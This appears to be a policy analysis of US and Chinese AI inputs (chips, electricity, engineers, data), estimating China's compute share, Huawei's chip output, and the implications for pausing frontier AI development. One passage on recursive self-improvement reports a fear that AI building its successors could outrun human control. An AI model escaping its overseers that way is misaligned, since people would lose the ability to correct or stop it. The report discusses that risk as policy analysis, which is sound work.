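# China and the United States in AI Inputs: Computing Power, Energy, Talent and Data, and What They Mean for a Pause

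## The four main inputs to AI and why a pause raises the question of China

Building an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system takes four main inputs: computing power, electricity, skilled people and data. The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in developing these systems, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running index by the research institute Epoch AI. American companies hold many more of the chips that AI runs on, while China generates more electricity and trains more engineers.

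That imbalance matters to a political argument that grew louder in 2026. After a run of safety incidents, the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, and opponents answered that China would use the time to catch up. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told journalists in September that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development because "then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He preferred to let companies regulate themselves, with independent auditors and more transparency as guardrails. A day later, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which reported the view of Chinese experts that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to stop share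 the aim of containing China.

A pause is a halt to training more capable models. It is unilateral if one country stops and joint if both do. Johnson's warning is about a unilateral pause. Pacing means that developers slow the growth of AI capability without stopping it, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

Whether China would catch up during an American pause depends on the length of the pause and the size of the American lead, and Johnson does not specify either. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and the capability gap is the number of months before the best Chinese model matches what the best American model could already do. If American developers froze their work and Chinese developers continued at almost any speed, the Chinese would eventually reach the level where the Americans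 stopped. The claim is therefore close to certain for a long enough pause and probably false for a pause of a few days.

Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the United States can slow down without losing its real advantage over China, which is a lead of several years in computing power rather than a lead of a few months in research. On this view, China could match an American model but not run nearly as many copies of it. Parrack assumes that American companies keep deploying AI while they hold back research, so the argument applies better to pacing than to a full stop.

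### What each input does

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it does well on a very large body of examples. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Both take computing power and electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training. In 2024, most of the computing power for research and training went to experiments rather than final training runs. A ban on training would therefore leave a company like OpenAI with about half its chips doing their usual work and the rest free to serve more customers. The ban's drafters would have to decide whether experiments count as training.

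**Compute** is the computing power of specialised AI chips, used both to train models and to run them. These chips perform many simple multiplications and additions in parallel, and thousands of them work together in a data centre. An old chip may do a small fraction of the work of a new one, so analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated processing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak number of operations per second on 8-bit numbers (a compact format now common in AI work) by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so one million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. These figures use rated performance, and a chip delivers less when it has to wait for data from its memory or from other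 chips.

**Electricity** powers the chips. A single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven running continuously, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The whole data centre needs roughly twice the rated draw of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling use power too. Where the grid cannot supply enough, expensive chips sit in warehouses. American AI companies now warn that their country could lose the race with China because of energy, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). They also want power for their own data centres.

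**People** design the models and keep the computers running. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) identifies four technical roles in *The Weakest Link*. Research scientists develop new methods, and research engineers write the software for testing them quickly. Data centre engineers get huge numbers of chips to work as one machine and to recover when some fail. Product engineers turn a model into something people will use, which can matter as much as the model itself. Programmers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020, but mass use began only when OpenAI released a simple chat interface to its technology in late 2022.

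**Data** is what a model learns from, and each stage of training uses a different kind. In ARI's outline, pretraining gives the model general knowledge from trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Fine-tuning then teaches it to follow instructions, using millions of examples that people have carefully selected. For harder reasoning, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This stage needs millions of problems with checkable solutions, or simulated environments to practise in. A country with a vast store of ordinary text could still be short of these problems or environments.

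All four inputs require money. Epoch AI estimates that chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies that give a breakdown, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026 alone. American companies have far more revenue to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But money doesn't guarantee that a company can buy all the chips it wants. Most of the big American developers say they want more than they can get, and Chinese developers face legal barriers as well as the shortage.

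Algorithms are the methods developers use to build and train models. With better algorithms, developers can train an equally capable model with less compute, or a more capable one with the same amount. This is the main reason skilled people can make up for some of a chip shortage, though how much is disputed.

### Why a surplus of one input does little

The inputs are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others are plentiful. Chips and electricity are the clearest example. OpenAI's data centres had about 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025 and, on Epoch AI's estimate, about 1.7 million H100e of compute, or roughly 1.1 kilowatts for each H100e. At that rate, a country with 1 million H100e of chips and 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre power would need only 1.1 gigawatts to run its chips, so it would already have unused power.

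| Change | Chips (million H100e) | Power (gigawatts) | Compute it can run (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Twice the electricity | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Twice the chips | 2.0 | 1.5 | about 1.4 |
| Twice both | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The country can run only as many chips as it both has and can power. Its limit is chips, so it could not run any more of them even if it doubled its electricity. Doubling its chips would help until the power ran out.

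In practice, one input can make up for another a little more than the table suggests. A country with cheap and plentiful power can run inefficient chips, and chips differ widely in efficiency. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020. Abundant electricity therefore makes poor chips more useful, but it doesn't increase the supply of them.

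ARI argues that a country needs all four inputs to build AI. Without energy, it cannot run its chips; without data, its models have nothing to learn from; and without talent, nobody can build the systems. ARI therefore says AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input". It sees possible Chinese advantages in energy, data and talent, and concludes that the United States should try to lead in every input. That goes further than its argument supports, because if the weakest input sets the limit, a country needs enough of each input and gains very little from a lead in one that is not holding it back.

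Anthropic puts almost all the weight on computing power. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the company accepts that talent, data and algorithms matter but calls each of them "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". Its strongest argument is that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which require chips, so a laboratory with more compute also tends to discover more ways to get more out of it. Anthropic therefore calls algorithmic progress a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it. The company has a stake in this argument because it sells frontier models in competition with Chinese developers, and in the same paper it asks Washington to tighten the rules that keep chips from them.

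Still, some support for Anthropic's view comes from China. Ostrovsky's *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (2026) quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang has an interest in saying this, since he would like to buy more chips. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 also showed how far a talented team could get with limited resources, which counts against the strong form of Anthropic's view and makes "irrelevant" too strong a word for what those researchers contributed. Anthropic's answer is that Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly by getting round the chip rules and copying American models.

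The two arguments lead to mostly the same conclusion about China, that compute is its weakest input and that more electricity or graduates alone will not remove that limit. They differ more over the United States, where ARI worries that electricity could become the weak point as the stock of chips grows.

AI is starting to change how the inputs combine. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build the next, more capable generation of AI, and Amodei names it as the main cause of a sharp acceleration since about the summer of 2026. Once AI agents do part of the research, chips supply some of the labour that used to come only from people. More compute then means both more AI agents doing research and more experiments, as Parrack argues, and a large population of human engineers may matter less than it did. Recursive self-improvement also makes a unilateral pause look more necessary,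 because of Amodei's fear that it could outrun human control, and more dangerous, because a country that continued with it while its rival paused might gain ground faster than in any earlier year.

### Gaps, controls and copying

The compute gap is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and its size depends on which chips are counted. One can count the chips that a country's companies own, the chips located on its territory, or the chips its companies can use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. Chinese companies can also rent chips, including chips in data centres abroad that they use over the internet, which is known as remote access. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at just over 5%, based on what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The share is about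 10% if one instead uses customs records to count the chips that have ended up in the country since 2022.

Export controls are US rules that require a licence to sell certain chips, chipmaking machines or related services to China. They began to cover advanced AI chips broadly in October 2022, and the US government has both tightened and loosened them since.

Customs checks cannot stop distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky that the gap between American and Chinese models would probably be wider without it. Parrack warns that distillation, together with the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets, could give China much or all of the American lead overnight. If that is right, a lead in models gives the United States little protection during a pause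 unless its companies can also guard what they have built. However, copying helps a follower approach the model it copies much more than it helps the follower surpass it, and during an American pause there would be no newer American model to copy.

The United States has a large lead in compute and a lead of some months in the models themselves. China is ahead in electricity and in the number of engineers it trains. Which country leads in top researchers and in data is disputed. Heim thinks the United States leads on most measures but warns about all of them: "The best metrics are the numbers we don't have." For now a shortage of chips holds China back, and much of its extra electricity is in reserve. If China gets enough chips, either because American rules loosen or because Chinese factories make them, its electricity supply could quickly become decisive.

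## How much AI computing power each country has

A handful of American companies own most of the world's AI chips. China's share is probably between 5% and 15%. Much of that range depends on whether one counts the chips China owns, the chips located there or the chips it uses, and the rest comes from missing information. Chipmakers seldom publish how many chips they sell, and when the newsletter ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, none would say.

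### How outsiders count the chips

The most common way to estimate AI chip sales starts from company accounts. Epoch AI takes a chipmaker's revenue from AI chips, splits it among the models on sale, and divides each model's share by its estimated price (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). AMD, for example, announced that its MI300 series had earned more than $1 billion in the second quarter of 2024. Analysts thought an MI300X cost $10,000 to $15,000, so $1 billion would buy between 67,000 and 100,000 chips. Huawei's accounts are less useful, so Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, whose figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

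Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners, using earnings statements and press reports. By this count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. The Chinese share was just over 5%, smaller than the share of each of the leading American owners, and it had been falling.

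Epoch AI counts chips by owner, so it credits a rented chip to the cloud company rather than the customer using it. It does not track which country a chip is in, and its main figure for China excludes smuggled chips. It also counts a chip when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before the chip is switched on.

Customs records come closer to showing where chips are. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's import data, explains that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so trade data show where the chips go next. Epoch AI estimates China's share of computing power at 10%, including the chips China makes itself, and the American share since 2022 at about 72%. 何 reports that the American share was 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is 18% when measured by number of chips, because many of its chips are less powerful.

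Trade data do not show who uses a chip, and they are accurate only if traders report shipments honestly. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An estimate based on the Malaysian records would miss more than $3 billion of hardware.

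Other researchers count computing clusters. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025, close to the customs figure. But these surveys cover China poorly. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound and leave China out of their chart of planned sites because they lack information.

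Surveys of all data centres, including those without AI chips, give a very different ratio. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of little more than 2 to 1. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells this data. They report that earlier published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15 and that vacancy rates are high. Data centres can hold ordinary web servers or empty racks, so the 2 to 1 ratio is very weak evidence of how much AI compute each country has.

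### ChinaTalk's two estimates

The broadest published count of what Chinese companies can use is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria. It adds up four sources of chips:

| Source | H100e (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
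| Chips abroad, through remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Zakaria says this is about an eighth of the world total, which Epoch AI puts at 20 million H100e, but it is 14%, closer to a seventh. He is least confident in the largest item in his estimate, and he wants the US government to require cloud companies to report their Chinese customers so that nobody has to guess.

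A companion article of the same title in ChinaTalk, by Nick Corvino, estimates China's computing power from what its AI systems do. Corvino estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, such as at night, so he divides by 55% and gets 431,000. He adds 128,000 for training, based on the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and guesses about how many such runs other laboratories make. This gives a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at a given moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or between jobs, which raises the total to 2.8 million H100e.

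The two estimates were made independently, and ChinaTalk takes the match as a sign that they may be on the right track. The match is weak support, because Corvino's answer would be 5.6 million with 10% in place of 20%, and 1.9 million with 30%. Corvino also seems to make a mistake in the last step. The 20% is meant to be the share of chips working at a given moment, but he applies it to a number that he has already raised to allow for idle chips. On his own figures, about 270,000 chips are working at a given moment, counting training as an average over the year. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published estimate.

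So Zakaria's count deserves more weight, if only because readers can check its parts separately. But it isn't independent of Epoch AI, since its numbers for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips come largely from there.

### From 5% to 13%

Epoch AI's 5% and ChinaTalk's 14% differ mostly in scope. Adding the smuggled and rented chips that the ownership count leaves out raises Epoch AI's 5% to roughly ChinaTalk's 14%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, based on court cases and reporting on the grey market. ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips combines known clusters abroad with an allowance for undiscovered ones.

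| Step | Added (million H100e) | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Chinese companies own through official channels | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 0.66 | about 1.7 | 8% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 1.03 | about 2.7 | 13% |

The world total stays at 20 million throughout, because it already includes the smuggled and rented chips under other owners.

These three numbers come from different models, so their sum is only a rough guide. China's share would be about 9% using the low ends of the ranges for smuggled and rented chips, and about 22% using the high ends. Some chips may also be counted twice. A server that goes missing from a Malaysian data centre could be in both the estimate of chips smuggled to China and the estimate of chips that Chinese companies rent in South-East Asia. The sum also omits some chips, because Epoch AI's ownership count covers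 Huawei but not smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. ChinaTalk attributes about 200,000 H100e to these smaller companies, which would add another percentage point to China's share.

Chips physically in China (the first two rows plus the smaller chipmakers) make up about 9% of the world total. The customs data give a similar figure, 10%, which lends the estimate some support, although those data run into 2026 and it is unclear how many smuggled chips they include.

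There are therefore at least three ways to measure the compute gap. The five big American companies alone own 13 or 14 times as much computing power as all Chinese companies. For chips located in each country since 2022, the ratio is about 7 to 1. Nobody has a good figure for the chips that American companies can use, because American clouds also serve customers all over the world. If Chinese companies rented all their chips from those five owners, the five would have about 66% of the world total left, compared with China's 13%, a ratio of 5 to 1. Parrack uses 9 to 1, which is between the first two ratios.

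The choice between these ratios matters a good deal for a pause. The 5 to 1 ratio is the best guide to what Chinese laboratories could do today. If the United States stopped its companies and their partners from renting chips to China, the ratio would be closer to 7 to 1.

All these ratios use rated processing power, which can understate or overstate what chips can do. China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip with slow processing but very fast memory. Those count as only 224,000 H100e, yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at inference. Counting each H20 as one H100 would more than double the computing power Chinese companies own, though a fair count for inference would also raise the figures for many American chips. Huawei's chips, which now supply more of China's compute than Nvidia's do, may fall short of their rated performance, and few outsiders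 have tested them.

### What has changed since the end of 2025

The 20 million total is badly out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which handles production of Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100e of those chips, about twice as much compute as Chinese companies had acquired through official channels in total by the end of 2025.

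Newer figures for China cover only parts of the total. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If those chips use 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, as OpenAI's data centres do, that would be about 1.4 million H100e, double Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling a year earlier. It would be about 3% of a world total of 50 million, the same share as before. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-centre capacity that big Chinese technology companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. These figures are not enough to calculate a new national total, so the 13% remains a figure for the end of 2025.

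### Why China's official totals do not settle it

Chinese officials publish their own totals, usually in exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a target of 300 exaflops for 2025 under "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a national programme to build data centres inland. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's count pointed to a government speech that gave a figure of 1,590 exaflops for AI compute alone at the end of 2025.

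The two numbers need not conflict, because the work in an operation depends on the length of the numbers involved. Chips handle short numbers much faster than long ones, and the 300 exaflops refer to 32-bit numbers, while H100e are based on 8-bit ones. In *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centres, 160 exaflops of 8-bit operations equal 81,000 H100e. At that rate, 1,590 exaflops would be about 800,000 H100e. But if the officials meant 16-bit operations, which AI chips typically perform at half the speed, the same total would be 1.6 million. The larger figure would fit the independent estimates of chips inside China quite well, while the smaller would be less than half of them. The reader's comment does not include the number format. A national total may also include older machines that nobody would use to train a modern model.

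Counts of data centres are a worse measure, because they don't show how many AI chips are inside. According to Hanso, China had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023, along with 60 centres for AI computing and 14 national supercomputing centres. A building's appearance can also be misleading. Huawei has built nearly identical three-storey data centres in three zones at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, but those in the northern zone have so few cooling towers that they are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips.

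### One big site compared with another

Horinger is probably one of the three largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's capacity from the cooling units visible on each building in satellite images. The heat these units can remove limits how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI scales this down because operators in the area reportedly fill about 76% of their racks.

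By August 2026 three of the four buildings seemed to be running. In some images the cooling fans showed coloured ghosting, a sign that they were turning. Cottier and Bye assumed the racks were full of the chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. That gives roughly 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100e in all.

The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100e of computing power. Horinger has about 7% as much, though the uncertainty in its estimate (36,000 to 141,000 H100e) allows anything from 3% to 12%. In late 2026, Colossus 2 alone has about as much compute as all Chinese companies together owned through official channels at the end of 2025.

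The study's main weakness is that satellite images can't show which chips are in a building. Cottier and Bye might also have missed a larger site elsewhere, but they searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, one of them also Huawei's. A secret Chinese data center the size of Colossus would need a lot of rooftop cooling equipment, which satellite images could show.

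According to Epoch AI's list of record holders, the largest AI data centre in the world in August 2024 was a Google site with about 80,000 H100e. Horinger reached that size two years later, in August 2026, while the record had been doubling every seven months. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

The size of a single site matters mainly for training. During a training run, thousands of chips each process part of the data, then combine their results before the next step. Links inside a data centre are much faster than links between cities, so a very large model is easiest to train in one place. Developers can split a run across several sites, but the run is somewhat slower and takes more engineering. Inference is easier to spread out, because a small group of chips can answer one user without waiting for the rest. A training run that took Colossus 2 a month would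 take Horinger 14 months if both sites performed as rated.

That is a handicap for the largest runs, but it doesn't stop Chinese laboratories from training good models. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same rated processing power as H100s. Horinger could do the same computation in about a day and a half at its full rated speed. Even if Huawei's chips ran at a third of that speed, and V3 actually took 50% more chip-hours than reported, as Corvino in ChinaTalk suspects, the run would take about a week.

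Chinese companies may also be able to train on large sites outside China. Zakaria doubts this, arguing that the distance causes too much delay. The reader who raised the official total objected that delay hardly hinders training and that China's limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about delay, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other and send little to engineers at home. If so, rented clusters are more useful than ChinaTalk suggests, especially those in South-East Asia, which have newer and faster chips than most of those Chinese companies can legally buy.

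## How many AI chips China can make itself

Chinese companies could lose access to the chips they rent abroad or buy from Nvidia whenever Washington changes its rules. Chips from Chinese factories carry less of that risk. In Huawei's press release *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026), its rotating chairman Eric Xu says that the company's chips may be less advanced but "at least their supply is assured". He also admits that Huawei cannot make enough to meet demand in China.

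Huawei accounts for roughly 80% of the AI compute that China makes itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 (*Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, 2026). Together, those chips would have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia produces that year.

### From design to a working chip

Huawei designs and sells AI chips under the name Ascend. Its flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, can do about a thousand trillion operations per second (1 petaflops) on 8-bit numbers, half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei had to design it around what Chinese factories can supply. The 950 has two dies, or pieces of processor silicon, of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the previous model, the 910C. The 950DT version has fast memory and suits training. The 950PR version has slower memory, probably because the fast kind was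 too scarce. Huawei aims it at the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but moves less data in and out of memory than generating the answer does.

To turn a design into silicon, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto a wafer with light. The most advanced machines come almost exclusively from the Dutch company ASML, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, the foundry (contract chipmaker) that produces most of Huawei's processors, has to print fine patterns with older machines in several overlapping exposures, which is slower and leaves more room for error. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have advanced machines of its own until after 2030. Until then SMIC would be stuck with processes of the 5-nanometre class. (These labels are names for generations of technology, and a smaller number means more tightly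 packed transistors.)

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and it will probably keep that twofold advantage through 2030. SMIC also discards a larger share of the chips it makes. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's reported yield, the share of dies that work, below 50% for 7-nanometre chips, compared with 90% at TSMC.

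Low yields probably explain why the 950 uses smaller dies. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−D × A), where A is die area and D is the number of defects per square millimetre. Suppose 70% of dies work when they are 137 square millimetres, the size of a Huawei phone chip. At the same defect rate, about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but only 18% of 665-square-millimetre ones. Low yields were less of a concern for Huawei when TSMC made many of its dies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got round the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company, Sophgo.

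SMIC's business is growing. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8% of sales in China. These figures cover every kind of chip SMIC makes, so they are weak evidence about AI processors.

The next component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data over thousands of very short wires. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and US rules have largely stopped them from selling it to China since the end of 2024. Chinese firms stocked up beforehand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. Huawei has been drawing on that stockpile, along with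 smuggled memory, and will probably exhaust it in 2026.

China has barely begun to produce its own HBM. By August 2026, CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, was making small quantities of a recent generation, HBM3E, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, put the yield at 20% to 30%. SK Hynix's yield is about 70%, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production*. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Reuters reporting, about 30% of CXMT's production survives the making of the memory dies and 70% of that survives the later steps, for an overall yield of 21%. CXMT's HBM3E performs more like the previous generation, HBM3. In late November, Downing (2026), in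 *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping HBM under its own brand without naming a supplier.

Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a thin slice of silicon wiring. China is relatively strong at this because foreign chip companies have outsourced packaging to firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades. It can also still import most of the machines that bond dies together, though US rules cover some of the tools for making vertical connections through the silicon. Huawei will need this skill to meet its plan of doubling performance with each generation from the Ascend 950 to the 970 in late 2028, a fourfold gain. SMIC's next process will add only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the gain must come from putting more silicon into each package. Each package that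 fails will then waste more silicon.

The last requirement is software. CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips, has been used and debugged for many more years than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. A single Ascend chip can work well enough. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by DeepSeek in which a 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, or roughly 80% of the 910C's theoretical maximum. Keeping thousands working together is harder. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks CANN could become competitive as more Chinese developers use it and report its faults. For now, they still choose Nvidia when they can.

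China's dependence on foreign suppliers extends well beyond AI. *China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, traces chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and models a Taiwan crisis and a trade split. It finds that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. For AI chips, however, a Taiwan crisis might hurt the United States more, because TSMC makes Nvidia's processors and Huawei has already lost most of its access to TSMC.

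### Nvidia's 25-fold lead in 2026

Epoch AI builds its estimate of Huawei's output from the memory available for each type of chip:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
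| Total | | 1.5 million | about 870,000 |

The last column counts each 950 as about 0.5 H100e and each 910C as 0.76, based on their rated performance. The sum is close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100e. The estimate for Nvidia is 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e.

Nvidia produces 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei (5.9 million compared with 1.5 million). Its average chip has 3.9 H100e of computing power and Huawei's has 0.59, a 6.6-fold difference. Nvidia's total output of computing power is therefore 26 times Huawei's, which Epoch AI rounds to about 25. Even at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, it would produce only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

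The 2026 estimate for Huawei may be slightly too high. Xu said in September that the company was still testing its 950DT systems and would not supply them on a large scale until the end of 2026 or early 2027. If all 320,000 of the 950DTs slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 total would fall to about 720,000 H100e, or 3% of Nvidia's.

If Huawei makes 80% of China's domestic compute, all Chinese chipmakers will produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. Google's chips add millions of H100e to the American total, so counting all chipmakers in both countries would probably leave the ratio of American to Chinese compute near 25.

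Huawei's main Chinese rivals are Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba's T-Head, and they need the same scarce memory as Huawei. CXMT sent samples of its HBM3E memory to T-Head and Cambricon in October, according to EconoTimes. These companies also need factories that can make their designs. Biren's 2022 chip, the BR100, was reportedly the fastest AI chip on the market for a short time, but Biren never made it in large numbers because export restrictions cut off its supply of TSMC wafers.

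Investors are more optimistic about Huawei. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) cites market expectations that capacity for the Ascend 950 and its successor, the 960, will rise from tens of thousands of chips a month to more than 100,000, or even several hundred thousand. A rise to just over 100,000 would be little change, since the table above already implies an average of about 90,000 Ascend 950s a month. Several hundred thousand would require far more memory than CXMT can supply today, unless Huawei relied on the slower kind. These expectations come from an investment director commenting during a rally in chip shares, so they deserve less weight than a count of components.

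### Why memory is the limit now and performance is the limit later

With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make just the 240,000 chips in the third row of the table, and Nvidia's lead would be nearly 200-fold. Epoch AI splits this lead into two factors, the difference in how much usable HBM each company has and the difference in how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte.

| Year | Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte | Combined lead |
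|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

The memory gap is by far the larger one in 2026, but it shrinks as CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, expand production and waste less of their output. The gap in compute per gigabyte grows because Nvidia is improving its processors much faster. The next Ascend will have 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that a system of 4,096 of these chips delivers 8,000 petaflops, which implies nearly 2 petaflops per chip, about as much as one H100. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, expected in 2028, could have over nine times the computing power with slightly less memory.

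By 2028 the gaps in memory and processors are almost equal, so memory will still limit Huawei about as much as its processors do. If Chinese memory production keeps growing after that, processors will become the larger constraint. Huawei could then use more processor silicon for each gigabyte of memory, but it might run short of wafers from SMIC.

### Projections to 2030

The forecast for 2028 uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers take more. It adds another 10% for HBM from XMC and assumes that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

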